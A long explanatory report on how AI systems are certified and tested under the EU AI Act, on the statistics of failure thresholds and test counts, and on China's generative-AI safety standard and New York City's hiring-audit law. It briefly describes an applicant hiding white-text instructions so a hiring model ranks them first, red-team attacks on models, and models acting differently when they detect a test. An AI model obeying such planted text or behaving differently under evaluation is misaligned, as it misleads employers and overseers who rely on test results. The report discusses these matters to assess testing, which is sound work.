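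Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can later trace risky situations and monitor how the system works in use. It prescribes particular entries, such as when each use began and ended, only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. For the hiring tool, the developer decides which events are relevant. A sensible log would show which version of the model ranked each application.

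Under Article 19, the developer must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Suppose the hiring company keeps its logs for only six months. If it discovers in February that its June update gave lower scores to applicants with career gaps, it will no longer have the June logs.

### Accuracy, robustness and quality management

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout its life. The developer declares the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Customers therefore get an accuracy figure, which neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework guarantees, but the developer chooses the metric. An employer could read that the hiring tool is 75% accurate without learning that it finds fewer than a quarter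 of the strongest applicants.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) uses "accuracy" in an unusually broad sense, to mean a system's capability to perform the task for which its developer designed it. The share of correct answers is only one possible measure of this. The broad meaning suits the variety of systems the Act covers, but it also means that "accuracy" figures for competing products may not be comparable.

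Robustness concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies. The hiring tool should give about the same score to an application whether it arrives as a PDF or a web form. Cybersecurity concerns deliberate attacks, such as an applicant hiding white text on a white page with instructions for the model to rank the application first. If the system also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets that act's essential requirements, the amended AI Act treats the cybersecurity part of Article 15 as met, so the developer can reuse that evidence.

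Article 17 puts these duties into a quality management system of written policies, procedures and instructions. These cover data management, risk management, which tests to run before, during and after development and how often, the reporting of serious incidents, and who is responsible for what. Companies can scale the system to their size, but both the original Act and the European Union's amending regulation require them to keep the "degree of rigour" needed for compliance. Article 17 calls for evidence of the developer's process, while Articles 9 and 15 require the file to contain measurements of the product.

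The table applies each step to the hiring tool.

| Step | Fixed by law | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, Article 9 | Which kinds of harm to consider; tests before sale; thresholds written first | How large a gap between men and women is acceptable |
| Data, Article 10 | An examination for bias; stated assumptions | Which old applications are representative enough |
| Technical file, Article 11 and Annex IV | The minimum contents; signed test reports | The intended purpose; the case for the metrics |
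| Logs, Articles 12 and 19 | Automatic recording; at least six months' storage | Which events the tool records |
| Accuracy and robustness, Article 15 | A declared accuracy level and metric | The metric, and the level that counts as appropriate |
| Quality management, Article 17 | Written procedures on listed subjects | What the procedures say; how often to retest |
| Conformity assessment, Article 43 and Annex VI | An assessment before sale; a signed declaration | The verdict |

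### Who accepts the file

The hiring tool goes through internal control under Annex VI. The developer verifies its own quality management system and technical file, and checks that the development process and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the file. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. The first person outside the company to read the file may be an official who requests it after a complaint.

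A substantial modification requires a new assessment. However, if a system continues to learn after sale, the developer can describe planned changes in the original file and make them without a new assessment. How much the developer describes in advance therefore affects how often anyone re-examines the system, even internally.

The 2026 recitals confirm that, among Annex III systems, only biometric ones currently need notified bodies. Suppose a company sells a face-recognition system that picks banned supporters out of a football crowd. It applies to one notified body and declares in writing that it has not sent the same application to another, so it can't submit the file to several at once to find the most lenient.

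The notified body first assesses the quality management system and then the technical file. In the European Commission's text of Annex VII, it has much broader powers over the evidence than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant to its task, remotely if necessary. It can require the developer to provide more evidence or run more tests. If it isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

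A notified body may examine the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary to assess conformity, it has exhausted all other reasonable means, and it has made a reasoned request. These conditions protect trade secrets, but they also mean that the body usually has to judge a model by its behavior on test data.

The notified body issues a certificate if the system conforms, and otherwise refuses and gives detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the developer has to retrain the system before applying again, which may cost far more than correcting a document. After certification, the developer must report any change that could affect compliance. The notified body periodically audits the quality management system and can run more tests during those audits. It also has access to the premises where the developer designs and tests its systems.

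This makes the evidence more reliable, but the Act gives the notified body no figure to compare it with. Suppose the stadium company sets a threshold of one false match per 10,000 faces, and the system meets it in tests. In a crowd of 50,000, the system would wrongly flag about five people at every game. The notified body can repeat the test, or ask for separate results for women or for people with darker skin. It can also argue that the threshold doesn't suit the purpose. If the company replies that stewards check each match by eye before they stop anyone, the dispute is then about how much inconvenience to innocent supporters is tolerable, and Annex VII provides no way to settle it.

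AI in regulated products goes through the conformity procedure that the product's own law prescribes, with the AI Act's requirements added. Notified bodies that already work under those product laws may also assess AI systems if they meet certain conditions on competence and independence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### One harmonised standard and nine gaps

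The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards in ten areas, to give developers a route to the presumption of conformity. It made its first request in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request and set a new deadline of 31 August, about ten weeks later. The two bodies missed that deadline too, according to the European Parliament. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that they adopted "an exceptional package of measures" in October 2025 to speed up the work.

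They have finished one of the ten, EN 18286:2026, which sets requirements and gives guidance for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system. It applies to AI developers in any sector. CEN-CENELEC links it mainly to Article 17 and says it covers governance, life-cycle control, documentation and consistency in how companies develop and maintain their systems. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes legal effect.

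Each harmonised standard has an annex, Annex ZA in EN 18286, that matches its clauses to the articles of the law. Lawyers read this annex closely because the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements it matches. The European Commission's request requires the annex to list any relevant requirements that the standard covers only partly or not at all. It also says that a clause that only refers to another standard doesn't count as covering what that standard deals with.

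This second rule matters for EN 18286 because Article 17 requires the quality management system to include risk management and data management. A quality standard can require the hiring company to have a risk management system, but it can't create a presumption that this system satisfies Article 9 unless it also contains the technical detail. EN 18286 leaves accuracy, robustness, logging, human oversight and dataset quality to other standards.

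The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists most of the drafts for the other areas.

| Area the Commission requested | Document | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft out for enquiry, May |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development, July |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development, July |
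| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project begun, August |
| Robustness | No separate draft among the major projects listed | Still awaited |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development, July |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July |

Of the standards that bear on thresholds, the one on risk management is the furthest along. Its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national members for enquiry in May. The accuracy standard is well behind. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from an EU-funded programme that supports standards experts, says the planned standard will contain terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's project page, gives the start date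 as 4 August 2026, 16 months before the rules apply to Annex III systems. EN 18286 took more than three years from the first request to publication, although work on accuracy may well have begun before the project's formal start.

If standards are late, the hiring company mostly faces more legal uncertainty, since it can assess itself with or without them. The stadium company would be affected more, because a biometric developer may assess itself only if it has applied such standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. If neither exists for the technical requirements in December 2027, all biometric developers will need a notified body to assess their systems. The amended Article 43 has a similar condition for regulated products. Where product law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied standards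 or specifications that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements.

CEN and CENELEC, which write these standards, are private organizations, and a non-governmental organization complained to the EU's ombudsman that the Commission had not done enough to make their work transparent, inclusive and accountable. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration, since the Commission had taken concrete steps. Two days later, the office still asked the Commission to ensure more openness from the standards bodies (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The standards so far contain no numerical limits. If they did, secrecy would be a serious problem, because a closed committee would be deciding how often a system may treat people wrongly.

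### Whether "acceptable" needs a number

In EU product law, legislators usually write broad requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. Article 9 gives no number for acceptable risk, and the current draft of the risk management standard leaves developers to set their own threshold. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* says in its abstract of the draft that developers must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" and that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

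The obvious criticism is that a requirement to keep risk acceptable barely constrains a company that profits from the product and decides for itself what is acceptable. Suppose two companies build equally good hiring tools, each with a three-point gap between men and women. One accepts a gap of up to five points and starts selling. The other has set its limit at one point, so it spends another six months reducing the gap. Both have followed Article 9, but the less demanding company has won the customers. Applicants bear the risk but had no say in either limit, and both products carry the same CE marking.

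The usual reply is that thresholds have to depend on the system's purpose. Annex III covers systems that control gas supplies, mark exams, assess asylum claims and rank job applicants. A 1% failure rate might be excellent for a hiring tool but unacceptable for a gas network. The units would also differ, since engineers would count dangerous failures per hour for the gas network, while a hiring company would count errors per applicant. Any single figure would be far too lax for some systems and impossible for others to meet, and legislators would have to amend it as the technology improved.

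This reply shows that one number can't work for the whole Act, but it doesn't show that the developer should choose the number for its own product. Somebody else could set one limit for hiring tools and another for exam marking. The European Commission leaves room for that in its request, which covers metrics to measure accuracy "against suitably defined levels" for certain kinds of system, where this is justified. The disagreement is about whether a public authority, a standards committee or the developer should set the figure for each purpose.

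The case for having someone other than the developer set the threshold looks strong for physical safety, because people broadly agree on what counts as an injury and can count injuries. It is weaker for fundamental rights. If a standard allowed a gap of up to three points between men and women, employers might assume that any gap within that limit was permitted, while a court could still find that a two-point gap was unlawful discrimination in a particular case. A fixed limit would also ignore innocent explanations for a gap, such as a difference in relevant qualifications. A standard could reasonably prescribe which gaps a developer must measure, and on how many applications, without saying that any gap is acceptable.

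The law as it stands does limit the developer's freedom. Developers must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, whatever thresholds they set. If the hiring company has a second model that ranks just as well and has a gap of one point, it will struggle to justify selling the first, even though that model's three-point gap is within the company's own limit. An authority can make this argument without relying on a numerical threshold, but only if someone has built or at least looked for the better model. A company that never looks may have no evidence of one in its file.

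The draft standard's demand for "objective" criteria would help prevent developers from bending their own limits. Two people who apply objective criteria to the same test results should agree on whether the tool passed, so a manager could not approve a six-point gap after promising a gap of at most five. The demand would not prevent a developer from choosing a lenient limit, since a limit of 20 points would be just as objective.

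## How much testing a failure threshold implies

A limit on how often an AI system may fail also determines how much testing the developer has to do, though the people who set the limit often don't notice this. To show that a system fails less than once in a hundred uses, a developer needs about 300 tests without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, the developer needs about three million. Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act requires "probabilistic thresholds" but leaves the developer to work out how many tests a threshold implies.

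### Tests without a failure

Let p be the probability that the system fails a single test, and assume that the tests are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the others. The system then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants n to be large enough that a system with failure rate p would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

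| Limit on failures | Tests needed, all without failure, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| 1 in a billion per hour | About 3 billion hours |

The 95% means that a system whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a system with a clean run is good enough. A system that is better than the limit can also easily fail the test. To have an 80% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure, a system can fail only about once in 13,000 uses.

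Aviation's target for its most serious failures would require three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written for NASA in 1993. They calculated that 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

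They also considered a shortcut, fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about another 340,000 years.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, and ln(0.05) ≈ −3, so the formula simplifies to the "rule of three": after n tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Drug-safety staff use the same rule for side effects not observed in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

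*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that answers none of them harmfully has a failure rate below about 0.6%, if the assumptions hold. This would support a limit of one failure in a hundred requests, but not one in a thousand.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If a regulator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 100 requests or one in 200, then 520 clean answers should lower the probability they assign to the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result should lower it only from 50% to 44%.

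### When some tests fail

In the earlier example, the language model's developer sent 1,000 requests for dangerous help and counted nine harmful answers, a sample rate of 0.9%. The exact 95% binomial interval for the true rate runs from 0.41% to 1.70%. If the true rate were 1.70%, the probability of nine or fewer harmful answers would be only 2.5%, and if it were 0.41%, the probability of nine or more would also be 2.5%. Because the interval includes rates above 1%, the developer can't yet claim to be under a limit of 1%.

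Many developers use a simpler formula, based on the normal curve, that adds and subtracts about two standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. The formula does worst when a system passes every test. After 20 successful tests, for example, it gives an interval of 0% to 0% for the failure rate, which wrongly implies certainty that the system never fails.

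A developer can plan to allow a few failures, but it then needs more tests. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand takes 2,995 tests if no failures are allowed and about 4,740 if one is. The developer has to choose between these plans before testing starts. If it plans for 2,995 tests, sees one failure and then extends the run to 4,740, the system gets a second chance to pass, and one right at the limit passes nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%.

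### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, used the formula to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. American roads had 32,719 deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as one test, p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) comes to about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report came out, Google's whole fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

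Even 275 million miles is an optimistic figure, because cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance and so would almost always fail the test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and kill about 96 people. Injury rates are much easier to test. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the formula that gives 275 million miles for deaths gives only about four million for injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety from fatal crashes by test-driving alone.

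### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the test inputs are a random draw from actual use, that the trials are independent, that the system doesn't change, that nobody is choosing inputs to make it fail, and that someone grades every answer correctly. All of these assumptions can be false for AI systems, and they usually are for language models.

Benchmark prompts mostly come from researchers, who don't write like users. Imagine a model that never gives a harmful answer in English but does so once in 50 requests in Welsh. If 5% of requests are in Welsh, its overall failure rate is one in a thousand, but a test only in English would find no failures however long it ran. After launch, the developer can draw test prompts from its usage logs, but a law that requires testing before sale applies before those logs exist. Even representative prompts can give misleading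 results if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently (evaluation awareness).

Results are not independent when a test contains many versions of the same question. Suppose a developer writes 100 harmful requests and words each one 30 ways, for a total of 3,000 prompts. If the model refuses a request in one wording, it will probably refuse it in the others, so the 3,000 prompts provide less information than 3,000 unrelated requests would. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

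| Correlation within a group, ρ | Effective number of tests | Approximate limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that if results within each group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as one observation. The developer's 3,000 tests would then provide as much evidence as 100 independent tests.

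Real benchmarks have this problem. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the prompts were in 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, and found clusters in every one. In tests of two small language models on four sets of attacks, the paper estimated that the usual methods overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At a factor of 5.6, 2,995 prompts would count as about 535 independent ones, and a run with no failures would support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.6% instead of 0.1%.

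The usual corrections need a reasonable number of groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that they understate the uncertainty when a benchmark's questions come from only two to ten sources.

Language models often vary their answers to the same prompt, so running it only a few times can miss failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times on several models and found no failure in 82% of the combinations of prompt and model. But a prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in ten will produce none in three runs 73% of the time, so finding such failures reliably takes more runs.

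The assumption that the system doesn't change means every new version must be tested from scratch. The hiring company updates its system monthly and could perhaps run 2,995 automated tests each time, but not three million. And if a developer retrains its model on the prompts it failed and then repeats the same test, a clean result mainly shows that the model has learned those prompts.

When people attack a model deliberately, its failure rate on random requests doesn't predict the harm. If one random request in a million gets past the model's safeguards, ordinary users will rarely send one that does, but an attacker who finds one can send it a thousand times a day and post it online. Developers therefore employ red teams, testers who try to make the model fail.

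A skilled red team can also provide much more evidence per attempt if its success depends strongly on whether the model is safe. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark distinguishing a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. But a campaign that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence when it fails, and for a new model nobody knows the two percentages.

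The grader's accuracy is the assumption developers can most easily check, though many don't. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing harm from medical treatments, advises reviewers who find no side effects in a trial to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If a grader catches only two thirds of harmful answers, the developer needs about 4,500 clean results, not 3,000, to support a limit of one in a thousand. If the grader never recognizes some kind of harm, no number of clean results is enough. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will raise about 30 false alarms in 3,000 tests, and people will have to check them.

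Developers often use language models as graders because people are slow and expensive. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on a set of language questions and found error rates of roughly 28% to 36%. Because the models tended to be wrong on the same questions, the panel of nine provided only about as much information as two independent graders. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten gradings of an answer by the same model provided as much information as one or two independent gradings.

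### An official failure rate and a tool to check it

Article 9 lacks a limit set by someone other than the developer and a practical way to test against it. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes both. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to, such as street scenes with a certain amount of glare. Levy and Perl compare this to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some people will die even when drivers obey it. Then the developer uses a statistical tool to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes if that bound is no higher than the authority's limit. After a significant update, the developer tests the system again against the same limit.

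The tool is RoMA, which Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed for networks that sort inputs into categories. It needs no access to the inside of the network, and it works in four steps:

1. The tester takes one input, such as a photo of a cat, and makes perhaps 1,000 copies with small random changes to the pixels.
2. The network gives each copy a confidence score for every possible label, and the tester records the highest score for a wrong label.
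3. The tester checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, the tester rescales them with a standard formula (the Box-Cox transformation) and checks again. If that fails too, RoMA gives no result.
4. The tester works out how many standard deviations lie between the average score and the score that counts as a failure, and gets the probability of a failure from the normal curve.

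In one worked example, scores for a wrong label averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059, and a score above 0.6 counted as a failure. That threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 4% of randomly altered copies would fail.

RoMA needs far fewer tests than the zero-failure formula because it uses near misses. If a network scores a picture of a cat 0.58 for "dog", a plain count records only a success, while RoMA uses the score as evidence that the network is close to failing. But RoMA's estimate depends on the scores following a normal curve, even above the highest score observed.

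The scores often don't follow a normal curve. Levy and Katz tried 10,000 images, and fewer than 13% had normally distributed scores before rescaling. With rescaling, RoMA produced a result in 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another.

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares RoMA with an exact method that divides up the whole range of inputs and measures the share that fail. On six small artificial networks with failure rates between about 10% and 95%, the two methods agreed to within about one percentage point. That difference is small relative to those rates, but it is ten million times a limit of one in a billion. The exact method also ran for 24 hours on each of five networks for avoiding aircraft collisions without finishing. Levy and Perl mention the aircraft networks when they describe this check, but there were no exact results for those networks to compare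 with RoMA's.

Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic emergency brake, for which they set a failure limit of one in a billion per hour. The example illustrates the procedure and includes no measurements from a real brake. RoMA gives a probability per image, so the hourly limit has to be converted. If the camera takes ten images a second and one misread image counts as a failure, the brake can misread only about three images in 100 trillion. On a normal curve, that rate puts the failure score about 7.5 standard deviations above the average. A sample of 1,000 scores seldom includes one more than four standard deviations above the average, so it can't show whether the scores still follow the curve at 7.5.

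Suppose one altered image in 100,000 makes the network give a confident wrong answer. A random sample of 1,000 images will miss this 99% of the time, and the other scores may look normal. At that rate, in conditions like those of the test, the brake would fail about once every three hours. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so lead to an unsafe system being certified.

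*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA from single images to a whole category, such as all pedestrians. It ran RoMA on 100 images per category, averaged the results, and used a theorem called Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error in the average. It allowed an error of five percentage points, which may be good enough for comparing categories.

The inequality is impractical for tiny failure rates. In its basic form, it requires ln(1/α) / (2t²) samples to keep the error below t with confidence 1 − α. Levy and Perl say developers can calculate the sample size in advance for a limit of one in a billion with 99% confidence, but they don't give the number, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The zero-failure formula needs 4.6 billion tests for the same claim. A developer can reduce the larger number by assuming that the scores vary only within a narrow range, as gRoMA does, but gRoMA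 derives that range from the sample and, again, the normal curve.

The method suits language models less well than cameras. The 2025 study used RoMA on two versions of a small language model that labels sentences as positive or negative. When the researchers replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores weren't normally distributed even after rescaling. RoMA's estimates were still close, at 94.4% and 93.9% against true values of 94.6% and 93.8%, but the researchers knew this only because they could test every possible typing error.

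Levy and Perl accept that such estimates can't support a certificate, and suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the scores are normally distributed, for example by testing similar words instead of typing errors. But people who use language models make typing errors, so a certificate that excludes those errors is less useful to them. The method is even harder to apply to a model that writes essays or code, because the model doesn't choose from a short list of labels, and there may be no single wrong answer whose score a tester could record. The method also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or fairness, so it couldn't settle whether the hiring tool's gap between men and women is acceptable.

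An authority could adopt the first half of the proposal without the second. It could set a limit of one in a thousand for some kinds of failure, specify where the test inputs must come from, and accept 2,995 independent tests without a failure as sufficient evidence. This would require no assumption about normal curves. For a limit of one in a billion, it would have to ask for something other than test results, such as a proof about part of the system or a separate safeguard that works when the AI fails.

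## Rules that prescribe the test: China's generative AI standard and New York City's hiring audits

China's generative AI standard requires at least 90% of a service's sampled answers to be acceptable in a safety test. New York City prescribes a calculation for hiring tools, which an independent auditor must carry out and the employer must publish, but the city doesn't set a passing score.

### What a Chinese service has to pass

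China's Interim Measures on generative AI call for a security assessment, and developers submit a report on it when they file their services with the regulator. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, contains the current assessment methods. This standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the pass rates from an earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003. SAC/TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released that version in February 2024 after a preliminary draft in October 2023.

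An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight concern political and social content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system or harm to the national image, and nine concern discrimination. Most of the others are commercial violations or violations of personal rights, such as privacy. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

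| What the developer tests | Question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | None | Not specified | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
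| Answers, checked by people | At least 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | The same bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A model that refused every question would do very well on the 90% test, because a refusal seldom contains anything illegal. It would also pass the first refusal test, but it would fail the second, which consists of questions the model should answer. For a general-purpose service, these questions cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so its developer can't comply by making the model avoid politics altogether.

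The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% mark for answers are in the main text of the standard, while the other numbers are in an appendix labelled "for Reference". The catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* lists the whole standard as recommended. Its practical force presumably comes from the filing process. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the 2024 version sets a clear standard for the assessment in Article 17 of the Interim Measures.

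Under the 2024 rules, the developer can run the tests itself or hire an outside firm. If it runs them itself, the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign the report. The report marks each provision as met, not met or not applicable. A developer that misses a requirement can report that it partly meets the rules, with an explanation. The 2025 standard doesn't repeat these reporting rules, but it lists filing as one of its uses. It also serves as a reference for the authorities and outside evaluators. Neither document sets a consequence for failing.

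### A score of exactly 900 out of 1,000

Suppose a service gives acceptable answers to 900 of 1,000 sampled questions. It scores 90%, the minimum needed to pass. But the exact 95% binomial interval, calculated as for the nine harmful answers earlier, runs from 88.0% to 91.8%, so the service's true rate on questions of this kind could easily be below that minimum.

A service whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% would pass about one time in six, and one with a true rate of 91% would fail about one time in eight. Neither Chinese document limits the number of attempts. If the developer of the service with the 89% rate drew 1,000 new questions each time, it would have about an even chance of passing at least once in four attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate was at least 90%, a developer would need 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000 on a single attempt.

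The interval also doesn't show which questions the service failed. The appendix calls for at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political, social and discrimination risks, but only 20 on each of the other 14. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 20 on privacy, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. A service could therefore fail every question in ten categories of that size, answer everything else acceptably, and still score about 90%. A minimum score for each category would prevent this, but the standard doesn't have one.

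The score also doesn't measure how often ordinary users get bad answers. The developer builds the question bank around the 31 risks, so it probably contains far more provocative questions than people normally send.

### The calculation New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless the tools have had an independent bias audit within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. It covers a tool if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people.

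The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members who move forward. If a tool scores candidates, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median for all candidates. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group rate to get its impact ratio.

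The table shows both calculations for the hiring tool, which shortlisted 12% of 2,500 men and 9% of 2,500 women. The figures are based on the assumption that 1,300 of the men and 1,200 of the women scored above the median.

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate | Impact ratio (selection) | Above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio (scoring) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,500 | 300 | 12% | 1.00 | 1,300 | 52% | 1.00 |
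| Women | 2,500 | 225 | 9% | 0.75 | 1,200 | 48% | 0.92 |

The tool scores applicants, so an auditor could reasonably publish only the 0.92. But recruiters read only the applications near the top of the ranking, where the gap between men and women is wider. The scoring rate counts an applicant just above the median the same as the best applicant, although only the best applicant has any chance of an interview.

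The auditor has to repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The data must come from actual use of the tool. If there is too little of it for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, and the published summary must explain why. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

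The employer then posts the numbers of applicants, the rates and the ratios on its website. The law sets no passing ratio, so the employer can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.3. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and US employers have long compared their figures with a federal guideline, the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The hiring tool's ratio of 0.75 would fall below that threshold.

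The guideline is not the legal test for discrimination. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). A strict cut-off would be awkward for small groups, because a single selection can change the ratio considerably. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The city's rule lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids such erratic figures but means that the smallest minorities often have no published ratio.

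### Few published audits and little enforcement

A few months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits as if they were applying for jobs. Each spent up to half an hour per employer on company websites, LinkedIn and Indeed. They found published audits for 18 of 391 employers and the required notice to candidates for 13, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

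The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Some might not use such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs doesn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply. Two employers with the same software can reach different conclusions, and an outsider can't tell which is right. The study's title refers to this situation, in which a missing audit proves neither compliance nor a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' inquiries, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

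Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But employers could withhold bad results, and some apparently did. In interviews for a companion study, auditors reported that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. The auditors also thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of the four-fifths rule. Employers have a reason to withhold poor ratios, because publishing them could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit may cost far more than the city's fines, which reach $1,500 per violation per day.

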